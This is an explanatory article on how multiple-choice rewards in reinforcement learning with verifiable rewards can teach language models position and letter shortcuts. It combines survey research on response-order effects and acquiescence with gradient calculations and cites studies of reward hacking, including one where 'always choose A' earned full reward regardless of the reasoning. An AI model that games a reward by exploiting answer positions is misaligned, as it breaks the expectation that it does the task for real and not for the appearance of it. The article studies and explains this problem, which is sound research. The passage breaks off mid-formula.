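# How multiple-choice rewards teach models to exploit answer position and format

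## Multiple-choice questions as training rewards

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then adjust it to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

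The scorer can be another model that has learned to imitate human preferences. When a problem has a known answer, a short program can do the scoring instead. Multiple-choice questions suit such a program very well because it only has to check one letter. But the right letter earns the same score however the model arrived at it. If correct answers appear in some positions more often than in others, or if there are so few options that guessing often works, training can strengthen habits that have nothing to do with the subject of the question.

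Survey researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades. They give randomly chosen groups of respondents the same closed question, one with a fixed list of answers, but vary the order of the answers or the wording to measure how much the form alone affects the replies. Their work suggests which habits to look for in a model and how to test for them, although survey respondents, unlike models in training, aren't scored on the answers they choose.

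### One question through a training step

Suppose a training set contains this question: Which planet has the shortest day? (A) Mercury, (B) Earth, (C) Saturn, (D) Jupiter. The answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours, so the dataset stores the letter D with the question. The wrong options, Mercury, Earth and Saturn, are called distractors. Saturn is a good distractor because its day is only about forty minutes longer than Jupiter's. Mercury is a weaker one because it takes about two months to turn once. The answer key is the list of correct positions across the whole dataset, and it is skewed if some positions are correct more often than others.

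The training program puts the question into a prompt, usually with an instruction to reason first and then finish with a letter in a fixed format. The model answers this prompt several times, say eight. Because the program samples tokens at random, the responses differ in their reasoning and often in their final letter.

A checker then scores each response. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a documentation page for its training software, contains a working example about a dozen lines long. The code looks for the word "answer", a colon and a single letter, discards any letter that is not among the options, and compares the remaining letter with the stored one. A match earns 1.0 and anything else earns 0.0, including a response that argues correctly for Jupiter but doesn't give a letter.

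*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) writes the same arrangement in symbols. The model outputs a pair (c, a), where c is the chain of reasoning and a is the chosen option. The reward is r = 1 if a is correct and r = 0 otherwise, a formula that does not include c.

Real checkers differ in how they parse answers and award partial credit. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, trained models on questions about video clips with a parser that first looks for a marked answer block, then falls back on looser cues, such as a response consisting of one letter. They added a bonus for correct format, worth a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project on advanced science and mathematics problems, gives half credit when the label is wrong but the option text is correct. Under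 that rule, "B. Jupiter" would earn 0.5, while most of the schemes discussed here would give it nothing.

Training against a checker of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking the final answer against a stored correct one. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name. It adapted the usual method of training on human preferences by replacing the learned scorer with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts covered mathematics and following exact instructions. Multiple-choice questions came later. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for post-training against any automatically checkable signal,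 including unit tests for code.

### How the scores change the model

Eight rewards of 1 or 0 do not yet tell the algorithm how far to move the model. The most common way of getting from one to the other in the work discussed here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO grades each response against the other responses to the same question. The result is the response's advantage:

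A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If three of the eight responses to the planet question end in D, four in C and one in B, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each D response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each of the other five gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.21 and −0.72. The algorithm raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

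In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If one of the three D responses worked out the planets' rotation periods correctly and another reasoned that Jupiter must have the shortest day because it has the most moons, the update strengthens both chains of reasoning equally. Correct responses also receive a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one of the eight responses had ended in D, its advantage would have been +2.65, about twice as large, whether it reached D by sound reasoning or by luck.

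When all eight rewards are the same, nothing happens. Each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, and implementations add a tiny constant to it so that the division still works.) A question that the model always gets right therefore contributes nothing to the update, and neither does one that it always gets wrong. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of G responses contains both outcomes, if each response succeeds with probability p, as

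1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

When an open-ended question is far beyond the model, p is close to zero, so nearly every group is all wrong and the model learns nothing from it, which is harmless. If the same question has four options and the model guesses blindly, p = 1/4, and with G = 8 the formula gives about a 90% chance of a mixed group. A question about which the model knows nothing therefore still produces an update about nine times out of ten. The combined effect of these updates over thousands of questions depends on whether the correct letters follow a pattern.

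Each reinforcement learning step for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a language model from NVIDIA, used 128 prompts with 16 responses to each, or 2,048 responses in all. Before reinforcement learning began, the developers removed the tasks that the model already solved every time. Some versions of the algorithm, including those in *DeepSeekMath* and *Tulu 3*, also have a penalty called the KL term, which grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of a reference copy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a later NVIDIA project, omits this penalty, so its objective has no term that pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior, good or bad.

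### Why developers use the format

The plainest reason to use multiple-choice questions as training rewards is that their answers are cheap to check. NVIDIA advises that matching is usually faster, cheaper and more reproducible than having another language model judge the answer, which is the usual way to check answers written in words. *StructVRM* (2025) sorts problems by how easily a program can check them, puts multiple choice in the easiest class, and describes the feedback from exact matching as free of noise. This is true in the narrow sense that the same letter always gets the same score, but the score may not reflect understanding.

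The other reason is that multiple-choice questions extend RLVR to more subjects. RLVR was first used mainly for mathematics and code, where answers can be checked by comparing a number or running a program. Most of biology, medicine and law can't be checked this way, but these subjects have plenty of exam questions, and developers can have a model write more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used 135,000 multiple-choice tasks, mostly in science and technical subjects, built from information in reference documents, which was more than its two sets of competition mathematics combined. In one stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, multiple-choice questions made up about 55% of the data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained a larger model in 21 environments at once, including science and technical questions. In November 2026, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reused NVIDIA's published mixture,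 again with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the expected pattern and 0 otherwise.

The format has also spread to tasks with no single right answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) shows the model two responses to an open-ended request and asks which is better, A or B, so that a program can check the choice against a stored preference. But Guo and colleagues name several developers who drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open-ended ones.

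### What a correct letter leaves unchecked

Simple arithmetic supports the doubters. Guo and colleagues split the probability of a reward into two parts: correct choices that follow sound reasoning, and correct choices that follow unsound reasoning, which they call spurious rewards. A model might reason soundly on 20% of its attempts, always choosing the right option when it does, and guess among four options on the other 80%. It would earn a reward on 40% of attempts, and half of those rewards would be spurious. If the same questions were open-ended, almost none of the rewards would be spurious, because blind guesses rarely match the correct number or name.

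A spurious reward can come from luck or from a shortcut, a rule that earns the reward in training without doing the intended task. "Choose the longest option" would be a shortcut in a dataset whose writers worded the correct answers more carefully than the distractors, and so made them longer. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) used a training set in which "always choose A" was a perfect shortcut. The reward depended on the format of the response and the final letter, but not on the quality of the reasoning or whether it agreed with the letter.

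Mishra and colleagues skewed their answer key on purpose, but a key can also become skewed by accident. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the source file of GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, always stores the correct answer as option 1. If someone loads that file without shuffling the options, every correct answer will have the same letter.

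Sadhu and Cooper found a subtler case. Some of their source questions had several true options, and the conversion program kept only the last true one as the answer. In a test set of 300 questions, D was the stored answer to 52%, so a model that always answered D would have been marked correct more than half the time. Among the 105 questions with only one true option, D was correct in 28, close to the quarter expected from an even spread. The conversion rule therefore probably caused the skew toward D, and the same rule was used to prepare training questions.

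Multiple-choice questions written by models also put the correct answer in some positions more often than others. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that LLaMA models favoured A in two of the three tasks, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended toward B, and nearly all the models used D too rarely. Training data made from such questions will have the same skew unless the developer shuffles the options.

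### The letter and the place

A model can also have biases of its own. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, while label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its letter or symbol, regardless of place. The two are hard to distinguish in an ordinary list from A to D, where each letter always has the same place. The term "selection bias" covers both.

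Suppose a model answers D to the planet question. It may know that the answer is Jupiter, or it may favor the letter D or the last option. These explanations can predict different answers when the options are reordered or relabeled.

| Options from top to bottom | Knows the answer | Prefers the letter D | Prefers the last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mercury, B Earth, C Saturn, D Jupiter | D | D | D |
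| A Jupiter, B Saturn, C Earth, D Mercury | A | D | D |
| D Earth, C Jupiter, B Mercury, A Saturn | C | D | A |

When the options are in their original order, all three models give the same answer and earn the reward. Reordering the planets but not the letters reveals which model knows the answer, but the other two models' answers still match each other. Their answers differ only when the letters are in an unusual order.

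*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) shows this ambiguity in a system that answers questions about research papers. Over 50 multiple-choice questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. The sample is small, and Chauhan assumed that the correct answers were spread about evenly, but the lean toward D is still clear. Chauhan then asked each question again with the option texts moved among the labels and took a majority vote. This is a sensible fix, and it works without identifying the cause of the bias. Because the letters stayed in their usual order, D was always last, so the experiment cannot show whether the system favored the letter D or the last position.

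*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice tests, cites earlier work that traced selection bias to the letter tokens. That work found that models assign extra probability to certain letters before taking the options' content into account. Position also matters, at least when models write questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, removing the letters made the models put the correct answer first more often, so the uneven placement did not depend on the letters.

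On every four-option question with the options in ordinary order, the rules "answer D" and "answer with the last option" earn exactly the same reward, so training on these questions doesn't favor either rule. The difference shows only later, on questions in another format, such as one with ten options, where D is the fourth.

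## How option order and question wording sway people

A person who picks the last answer on a list may hold that opinion or may have picked it because it came last. One reply cannot show which, so survey researchers run split-ballot experiments, which give different versions of a question to randomly assigned groups. If the versions differ only in the order of the options, and the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is a response-order effect. Primacy effects favor options near the start of the list, and recency effects favor options near the end.

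Decades of such experiments produced seemingly inconsistent results, with some finding primacy, some recency, and others no effect. Satisficing theory, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed in 1991, helped explain the differences. In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) gave a sympathetic review of the evidence for his own theory but also listed findings that do not fit it.

### Good answers and good-enough answers

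One of Krosnick's example questions is whether unemployment or inflation is the most important problem facing the country. Answering it well takes four steps. The respondent first works out what the question means, including whether "most important" refers to the whole country or to people like them. The respondent then searches their memory, which might turn up a neighbor who lost a job, a grocery bill and something from last night's news. Next, they weigh these to form a single judgment, and finally they match that judgment to one of the options. Krosnick uses the term "optimizing" for carrying out all four steps thoroughly and without bias.

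This is a lot of work for one question, and a survey may have dozens. Some people take part only because someone asked them to, or because a university course requires it. Others begin willingly and get tired. People in both groups may start to satisfice, a term Krosnick borrowed from Herbert Simon for settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one.

Weak satisficing means going through all four steps, but carelessly. The respondent might remember only the grocery bill, decide that inflation is bad enough to count, and answer. Strong satisficing skips the memory search and the judgment. The respondent skims the question, looks for a cue in the wording that suggests a defensible answer, and picks arbitrarily if there is none. Krosnick treats the difference as a matter of degree, so a respondent can fall anywhere between full effort and almost none.

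Respondents can save effort in many ways, such as taking the first reasonable option, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, choosing the midpoint of a scale, endorsing the status quo, saying "don't know" or picking at random. Researchers can look for signs of most of these shortcuts. For example, someone asked to rate the importance of equality, freedom and happiness can call them all very important, and such identical ratings become more common toward the end of a questionnaire.

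People should be more likely to satisfice when the task is harder or when they are less able or less motivated. Obscure wording, facts that are hard to recall, distractions and an interviewer who reads too fast all make the task harder. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic, since someone with a settled view needs little effort to report it. Motivation depends on whether respondents care about the topic, enjoy thinking, expect the survey to be useful and are not yet tired. The theory can be tested because, if order effects come from satisficing, they should be larger in long surveys, on difficult questions and among people who find such questions hard.

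### Lists people read and lists people hear

The theory also predicts whether people will favor options near the start or the end of a list, depending on whether they see the options or hear them. This prediction applies to categorical questions, whose options have no natural order, like the one about unemployment and inflation.

A respondent with a printed list usually starts at the top. People tend to look for reasons in favor of a possible answer when they consider it, a habit known as confirmation bias. Survey writers rarely include absurd options, so the respondent will probably find a reason or two to choose almost any option. Thoughts about the early options then interfere with thinking about the later ones. A weak satisficer can skim the rest of the list or stop at the first option that seems good enough. Both shortcuts favor the early options, which produces a primacy effect.

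When an interviewer reads the options aloud, respondents can't control the pace. They have little time to think about each option before the next one interrupts, until the interviewer pauses for a reply after the last. The last option therefore gets the most thought, which mostly helps it because people look for reasons to support an option. It is also still fresh in short-term memory. Some respondents will go back to the first option and work forward, and the first items on a long list are the most likely to have reached long-term memory. But going back takes effort, which satisficers avoid. Krosnick therefore expected spoken lists to produce mostly recency effects, along with some primacy effects.

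When Krosnick sorted the old experiments by whether people had read or heard the options, most of the inconsistency in their results disappeared. Every order effect in the studies of printed categorical options was a primacy effect, and nearly all the effects in spoken questions were recency effects. But many of those studies are older than the theory, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

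Extra attention doesn't help an implausible option, because more thought only produces more reasons to reject it. A middling option can also look better right after a terrible one or worse right after an excellent one.

Order effects in rating scales, such as those from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", need a different explanation. Many people would be content with any of several neighboring points, so they may satisfice by choosing the first acceptable one they read or hear. Nearly all the order effects in rating scales were primacy effects, which favor the points presented first, including those in two studies that used spoken questions. But if satisficing were the whole explanation, these effects should have been stronger late in a questionnaire and when interviewers read faster, and they were no stronger in either case.

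### Thirteen qualities in two orders

One of the experiments in Krosnick's tally of printed lists was part of the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. They then asked for the single most desirable quality, the three least important and the least important of all. About two-thirds of the respondents saw the list in its usual order, and the rest saw it in reverse. The analysis covered the 1,351 people who gave complete answers.

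| Quality | Place in usual order | Place in reversed order | In top three, usual order | In top three, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Is honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is responsible | 10 | 4 | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
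| Is interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 2 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Support for honesty fell by more than 17 points, the largest shift in the experiment, when it moved from third to eleventh on the card, but it was still the most popular quality in both groups. Good manners fell from fifth to eleventh in popularity, while being considerate rose from sixth to third and being a good student rose from twelfth to seventh. Qualities near the middle of the card, which moved only a few places, mostly kept about the same support.

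Order had a large effect on one question but almost none a moment later, when the same respondents used the same card to choose the three least important qualities. By then they had already read the list once and set three qualities aside, so the task was probably easier.

The survey also recorded years of schooling and scores on a ten-word vocabulary test, two rough measures of how hard respondents would find the task. The researchers compared people who had no education beyond high school and knew at most six of the words with people who had some college education and knew at least seven. For the three qualities at each end of the card, all six shifts were statistically significant in the first group, but only one was in the second. Part of this difference comes from the groups' different sizes, but for four of the six qualities the shift itself was also substantially larger in the first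 group.

People in the experiment were not assigned to the two orders purely at random, and those who saw the usual order were better educated on average. Better-educated people tend to choose manners less often and curiosity more often. Since manners came first on the usual card and curiosity near the end, this flaw probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

In the 1984 results, both the spread of the answers and the way they varied together differed between the two orders by much more than chance would explain. This contradicts the simple version of an idea some researchers had hoped was true, that changing the form of a question would shift the percentages but leave the correlations between answers intact.

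Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden dimensions behind many answers, still found the same single dimension in both groups, running from conformity (obedience and good manners) to self-direction (sound judgment and curiosity). Each quality reflected this dimension to the same degree in either order. But the variation that the dimension did not explain was generally larger for a quality when it appeared near the top of the card, as we would expect if some respondents chose early options for reasons unrelated to their values.

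The relation between income and conformity did look different in the two groups. Respondents with higher incomes leaned away from conformity in both, but the correlation was −0.46 with the reversed card and −0.27 with the usual one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and has no obvious explanation. Someone studying income and values might have drawn different conclusions from the two cards, even though both measured the same underlying dimension.

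### Two options over the telephone

The best evidence on spoken questions comes from Gallup polls. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000, the largest set examined at the time. Interviewers read each question's two options in one order to a random half of the sample and in the opposite order to the rest. The researchers subtracted the percentage of people who chose an option when they heard it first from the percentage who chose it when they heard it last, so a positive number means recency.

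The average shift was 2.19 percentage points. That would happen if about 2 people in 100 always took the last option and order made no difference to anyone else. It could also happen if order swayed more people, but in opposite directions, so that the effects partly cancelled out.

Of the individual experiments, 19.2% showed a significant recency effect and 1.8% showed a significant primacy effect, which is no more primacy than chance alone would produce. Another 42.7% leaned toward recency and 35.2% toward primacy without reaching significance, and 1.1% showed no difference. Most of the experiments were too small to detect an average shift. With a typical sample of 853 people and a fairly even split between the options, the two halves of the sample had to differ by about six or seven percentage points for the result to be statistically significant.

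The recency effect varied with the wording. Holbrook and colleagues rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 1, based on its number of sentences, words per sentence and letters per word. Other things being equal, the effect was about 1.8 points larger for a question that scored 0.1 higher. It was 1.9 points larger when the options were complete sentences than when they were single words. It seemed slightly smaller for pairs of options that ruled each other out, such as "friendly" and "not friendly", but the evidence was marginal.

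The effect grew by about 0.03 points with each earlier question, or 1.2 points after forty questions. This trend was absent in the 285 experiments with no more than 20 earlier questions, perhaps because short interviews don't tire people enough.

Education mattered more, with an average shift of 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had finished it but not gone to college, and only 0.57 among those with at least some college education. Difficult wording mainly affected the first two groups. A rise of 0.1 in difficulty went with about 2.8 more points of recency in the least educated group and 2.1 in the middle group, but only 0.1 in the most educated. This strongly supports the theory, which predicts that difficulty will have a larger effect on people with less ability.

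Age made little difference overall. Respondents aged 65 and over shifted by 2.07 points and younger ones by 2.21, although difficult wording did affect the older group more. Working memory declines late in life, so older people should have shown more recency when they had to keep spoken options in mind. An earlier analysis of experiments from the 1970s had found an age difference. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that education may have been the real cause, because older Americans at that time had noticeably less schooling than younger ones, a gap that had narrowed by the late 1990s.

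The recency effect also depended on how the question was structured. Opening with "Which of the following" signals that options are coming, so people should wait for them. Other questions sound complete before any options are given. For example, one asks how the respondent feels about President Bill Clinton, then asks in a second sentence whether he is trustworthy or dangerous. People may start forming an answer after the first sentence. The recency effect was 1.5 points smaller for questions of this second kind than for those that signaled people to wait, and 4.5 points smaller in the least educated group.

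Holbrook and colleagues looked for the cause in recordings of 71 other interviews. Interviewers paused for an average of 0.38 seconds after a first sentence that sounded complete, and 0.32 seconds between the options of a question that ran on. The difference was marginally significant and came from just one question of each kind, so the pause remains a tentative explanation.

They mainly advised rotating the options routinely, which Gallup did but most survey organizations did not. When equal numbers of people hear each order, the advantage of being heard last cancels out in the total, though rotation does not correct any individual's answer.

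### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Many questions ask whether people agree with a statement or whether it is true, so they have no list of options to reorder. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree or answer yes, whatever the content.

Researchers can measure people's tendency to agree with whatever a question states by asking about a statement and its opposite. People who agree that they enjoy socializing should disagree that they don't enjoy it, so the two answers should have a strong negative correlation. In more than 40 studies that Krosnick reviewed, the average correlation was only −0.22. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, when the two percentages should have been the same.

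In seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while only 10% disagreed with both. Carelessness could explain some of these contradictions, but careless people should disagree with both about as often as they agree with both, so the imbalance suggests a preference for agreeing. In another eight studies, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than picked the same view when the question offered both sides. Krosnick estimated the average effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree, at about 10%.

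People favor "agree" even when there is no question. In some experiments, researchers told participants only to guess which answer the experimenter was imagining, and participants guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". On factual questions, people who say they are guessing choose "true" more often than "false", and people get more yes/no and true/false questions right when the correct answer is yes or true. A test made up mostly of true statements would therefore overestimate what people know.

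Psychologists have usually attributed acquiescence to personality, on the theory that agreeable people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements. Individual differences in acquiescence are fairly stable in the short run, with correlations of about 0.75 over one month and 0.67 over four months, but the correlation drops to about 0.35 over four years. People who acquiesce also tend to be more sociable and cooperative, but these links are weak, and most studies that looked for a link with conforming to other people's views found none.

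The tendency to agree also carries over only weakly from one set of questions to another, whereas a general trait should show up across both. When people answered two sets of agree/disagree statements on the same occasion, their tendencies to agree with each set had an average correlation of 0.34. For yes/no questions, the average correlation was 0.16. Part of the tendency seems closer to a passing mood, because its strength is more similar on questions that are close together.

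Sociologists have emphasized deference as an explanation for acquiescence. Respondents may agree out of courtesy and respect when they see the interviewer or researcher as having higher status. If so, people of lower social status should acquiesce more. Some studies found that they did, but just as many found no such relation.

Satisficing can lead people to agree with a claim in two ways. A weak satisficer starts by looking for reasons to agree, as most people do when they consider a claim, and gets tired before looking for reasons to disagree. A strong satisficer doesn't evaluate the claim at all and agrees because it is polite. Politeness could explain acquiescence without satisficing, but Krosnick uses it within the theory to explain why the effortless answer is yes instead of no.

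The evidence here is stronger. Acquiescence is more common among people with weaker cognitive skills and people who don't like to think. It increases when questions are difficult, respondents are tired or researchers encourage guessing. It is also more common on the telephone than face to face, perhaps because people feel less accountable by phone. If deference were the cause, we would expect acquiescence, if anything, to be more common face to face, where the interviewer's status should matter more.

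But people who consider a topic unimportant, have weak feelings about it or are unsure of their opinions do not acquiesce more than others, contrary to the prediction that they would because they have little reason to make an effort. The one study that looked for larger response-order effects among such people in categorical questions did not find them either. The effects of fatigue suggest that motivation still matters, but a lack of interest in the topic does not seem to be enough to increase either bias.

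### Looking for the right answer on an exam

Unlike opinion questions, exam questions have a correct answer, and a student who has to guess knows that somebody chose its position. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess Where*, found that test writers tend to hide correct answers in the middle of the list and that test takers tend to look for them there. In isolated questions, both groups preferred middle positions to the first and last by as much as three or four to one.

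People who write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle, with little if any awareness of doing so, according to *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002). Collections of these questions therefore usually have too many correct answers in the middle. Test agencies usually correct this by evening out the answer key, though Bar-Hillel and Attali would prefer random placement.

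To find out which positions test takers prefer, researchers have to look at wrong answers, because students who know the right answer choose it wherever it appears. In a typical four-option exam, Attali and Bar-Hillel found about 55% of wrong answers in the two middle positions, compared with the 50% expected if position had no influence. This preference is much weaker in real exams than in isolated questions. Over a whole exam, students seem to spread their answers across the positions, although less evenly than test writers spread the correct ones.

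A middle bias of this size still affects the results. Questions are easier when the correct answer is in the middle, as one would expect if guessers choose the middle more often. These questions also separate strong students from weak ones less well.

Satisficing theory does not predict this pattern, because exam options are usually printed and a student who is saving effort should favor the first. Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, recalls that it took more than ten years to find out why the middle should be special. Many studies had shown that people prefer the middle when they choose among identical things, such as cans of soup on a supermarket shelf, and exams at first seemed to fit the same rule. Then a student, Eran Dayan, studied restaurant menus and found a small but persistent advantage for items at the beginning or end of the list.

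Bar-Hillel concluded that these choices have different causes. A can in the middle of a shelf gets more attention and is often easier to reach. Diners have to read a menu item by item, and the first and last items in a sequence have a well-known advantage. Students also read their options one by one, but they are trying to guess where the test writer hid the answer. The ends of a list are conspicuous, so writers avoid putting the answer there and guessers look for it elsewhere. This is a reasonable account of all three cases, but Bar-Hillel developed it to explain results that were already known.

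A more ordinary explanation for wrong answers in the middle is that the most tempting distractors may be there. *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* (2021) tested this idea using nearly 319 million answers from 110 Chilean university entrance tests given from 2016 to 2020, each with 80 five-option questions. The most popular distractor was most often at C and least often at E. Distractors that fewer than 5% of students chose showed the reverse pattern and were most common at E. Test writers may think of the best wrong answers first, add weaker ones to fill the list and leave them in that order.

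This study's weakness is that it measured how tempting a distractor was by how many students chose it. If students favor C because of its position, any distractor at C will look more tempting than it is. A stricter analysis counted a distractor as the strongest only if it led the next one by at least five percentage points, which is more than position usually accounts for. The pattern remained, so position is unlikely to explain all of it. To separate the effect of position from that of tempting distractors, researchers would need experts to rate the distractors before any student saw them. Tempting distractors also cannot explain why question writers put correct answers in the middle.

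Researchers also disagree about how the position of the correct answer affects scores. The Chilean paper cites two studies that found questions easier when the correct answer was in the middle, two that found them easier when it was near the start, and two that found hardly any effect. Hohensinn and Baghaei, whose study is one of the two that found questions easier with the answer near the start, reported only very slight differences among the four positions on a high-stakes test.

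*Innocuous Exam Features?* used random variation in Colombian college entrance exams and found that applicants were 5% less likely to answer correctly when the right answer was D, the last option. When the share of correct answers at D in the mathematics section was one standard deviation higher, applicants' overall performance and their rate of admission to their preferred major fell by 3%. The disadvantage for D could come from a preference for middle options or for early ones. Checking whether applicants also did worse when the right answer was A would help tell these apart.

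Moving the correct answer can also move the distractors, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Positional effects on multiple choice items* examined the positions of both, using questions with three, four and five options. The position of the distractors affected how difficult a question was, but not how well it separated strong students from weak ones.

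## How a correct-answer reward can teach a position

If a model guesses on multiple-choice questions during training and the answer key favors one letter, the rewards alone will move its guesses toward that letter, even if it starts with no preference for any letter. This follows from a short calculation with simplifying assumptions. The same calculation predicts when the effect should be weak and which models it should affect most.

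### The push on a single letter

Suppose a model knows nothing about the questions and picks letter k with probability q_k, which is proportional to e^(b_k). The bias b_k is a number the model adds to that letter's score on every question. It can represent a preference for the letter, its position, or both.

If letter k is correct with probability P_k, the model's expected reward per question is R = sum_j P_j q_j. Raising b_k slightly increases q_k at the rate q_k(1 − q_k) and lowers every other q_j at the rate q_j q_k. Weighting these changes by the chance that each letter is correct gives the expected policy gradient, the average direction and strength of the push that training exerts on b_k:

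q_k (P_k − R) = q_k (P_k − sum_j P_j q_j)

A letter's bias therefore rises if the letter is correct more often than the model's guesses are, and falls if it is correct less often.

Suppose A is correct 40% of the time, the other three letters are correct 20% of the time each, and the model chooses each letter with equal probability. Its expected reward is 0.25. The push on A is 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.25) = +0.0375, and the push on each other letter is 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.0125. These pushes are small, but b_A is the same for every question, so they add up over the dataset. The pushes on the reasoning differ more from question to question and partly cancel.

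Training pushes the model toward always choosing A, the best strategy for a blind guesser, rather than toward choosing A 40% of the time to match the key. With this key, the push on A simplifies to 0.2 × q_A × (1 − q_A), which is positive at every q_A between 0 and 1. The push peaks at 0.05 when the model chooses A half the time and falls to about 0.002 when q_A is 1% or 99%. A model that starts out avoiding A will therefore be slow to learn that choosing it earns more reward.

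Under a uniform key, every P_k is 1/4, so R is 1/4 however the model distributes its guesses, and every push is zero. A model that guesses C 70% of the time gets the same average reward as one that guesses evenly. A uniform key therefore won't teach a blind guesser to favor a letter, but it also won't correct an existing bias.

That zero is exact for the plain policy gradient, but not for GRPO, which gives correct responses more weight when they are rarer. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, consider this a flaw on four-option questions, where a lucky guess can get the weight intended for rare good reasoning.

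When the key is uniform, the extra weight slightly corrects a model's preference for one letter, because the letters it seldom chooses get the largest boosts when they are correct. If a guesser picks A half the time and splits the rest evenly, GRPO with groups of eight pushes it away from A by about 0.02 on average. On the same scale, the 40% key pushes an even guesser toward A by about 0.08. The correction almost vanishes when the model chooses A 99% of the time.

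### What partial knowledge changes

Most models have some knowledge relevant to most questions, so a balanced answer key can correct a preference for one letter. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives A three times the weight of any other letter, and its knowledge of the subject triples the weight of the correct option. If A is correct, the weights are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the model chooses A 75% of the time. If B is correct, the weights are 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the model chooses A and B 37.5% of the time each.

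Without the preference for A, the model would be right 50% of the time wherever the answer was. The preference raises accuracy by 25 points on the quarter of questions where A is correct, but lowers it by 12.5 points on the other three-quarters. Because the model partly knows the answer, always favoring A now lowers its reward. Average accuracy drops to 46.9%, and the expected push on A's bias is −0.059.

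Knowledge can also limit how far a skewed key pushes the model. With the 40% key, the same model still gets a slight push away from A (−0.009). The pushes toward and away from A balance when A has about 2.6 times the weight of another letter, and the model then chooses A on roughly half of all questions. But if knowledge multiplies the correct option's weight by less than about 1.4, there is no balance point, and the preference grows until the model always chooses A. When A is correct on every question, as in the training set that Mishra and colleagues built, the preference never causes a wrong answer, so even good knowledge doesn't push against it.

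Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a related result about reasoning as a whole. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If α is greater than β, and groups are large and contain both correct and incorrect answers, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive expected advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one, both proportional to α − β.

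This is good news for RLVR as long as the assumption holds. A blind guesser facing four options and a uniform key has β = 0.25. With the 40% key, always guessing A raises β to 0.4. If A is always correct, β is 1 and sound reasoning can't do better, so the theorem no longer applies. Wen and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that pretraining gives models a strong sense of logic, but a model's logic doesn't affect how often A is correct.

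### Which models have the most to gain

A cruder model gives a rough forecast of who is most exposed. Suppose a model solves a share s of the questions, wherever the answer is, and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. If it starts guessing A on all the unsolved questions, its average reward rises by

(1 − s)(P_A − 1/n)

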